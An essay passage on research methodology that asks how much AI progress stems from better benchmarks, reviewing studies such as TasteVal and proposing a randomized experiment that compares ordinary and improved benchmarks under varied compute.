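None of these studies estimates how much AI progress would come from better benchmarks, and nobody seems to have done so elsewhere. All of them depend on benchmarks or similar tests, though. Ho and colleagues measured loss on old collections of text, for example, while Patel and Han used multiple-choice questions. If these tests are flawed, the studies could overstate the contribution of whichever input most improves the scores. Some of the progress attributed to data may also be due to benchmarks. Patel and Han's 2025 text came from filters that predict which pages will improve a model, and building such a filter requires a way to measure improvement.

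TasteVal comes closest to a measurement. For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the validation data, so the models had to judge for themselves whether they were making progress. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. On these figures, having a clear score helped about as much as doubling the compute. With only four problems, neither fall was statistically significant. The human experts had worked with the score, so the lower multipliers don't show how models compare with people when neither has one. The trial also compared a very good measure with none, whereas the dispute is about replacing mediocre benchmarks with better ones.

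A proper study could borrow the design that Cunningham and colleagues propose for labour and compute. Researchers would give teams, or AI agents, the same data and goal. They would randomly assign each team either an ordinary benchmark or a version of it with correct labels, more questions and better coverage of the ability. Half of each group would also get twice the compute. The result would show how much extra compute it takes to make up for a worse benchmark, and researchers could compare that directly with the 12-fold gain from better text.

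An experiment lasting a few weeks would miss the slower harm a bad benchmark can do by misdirecting a whole field. Measuring that harm would require following many research areas that adopted better benchmarks at different times, much as Ahmed and Wahed used the arrival of deep learning. But researchers tend to build benchmarks for problems that already look solvable, so progress in those areas might have sped up anyway.

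Either study would need a final test of whether the systems had really improved, and that test would also need construct validity. If researchers had a cheap test they could trust, they would already be using it as the benchmark. But the final test can be slow and expensive, because each team needs it only once. Reiter's clinical trial of letters to smokers would have been impractical for comparing small changes to the program every day, but it suited a final check.
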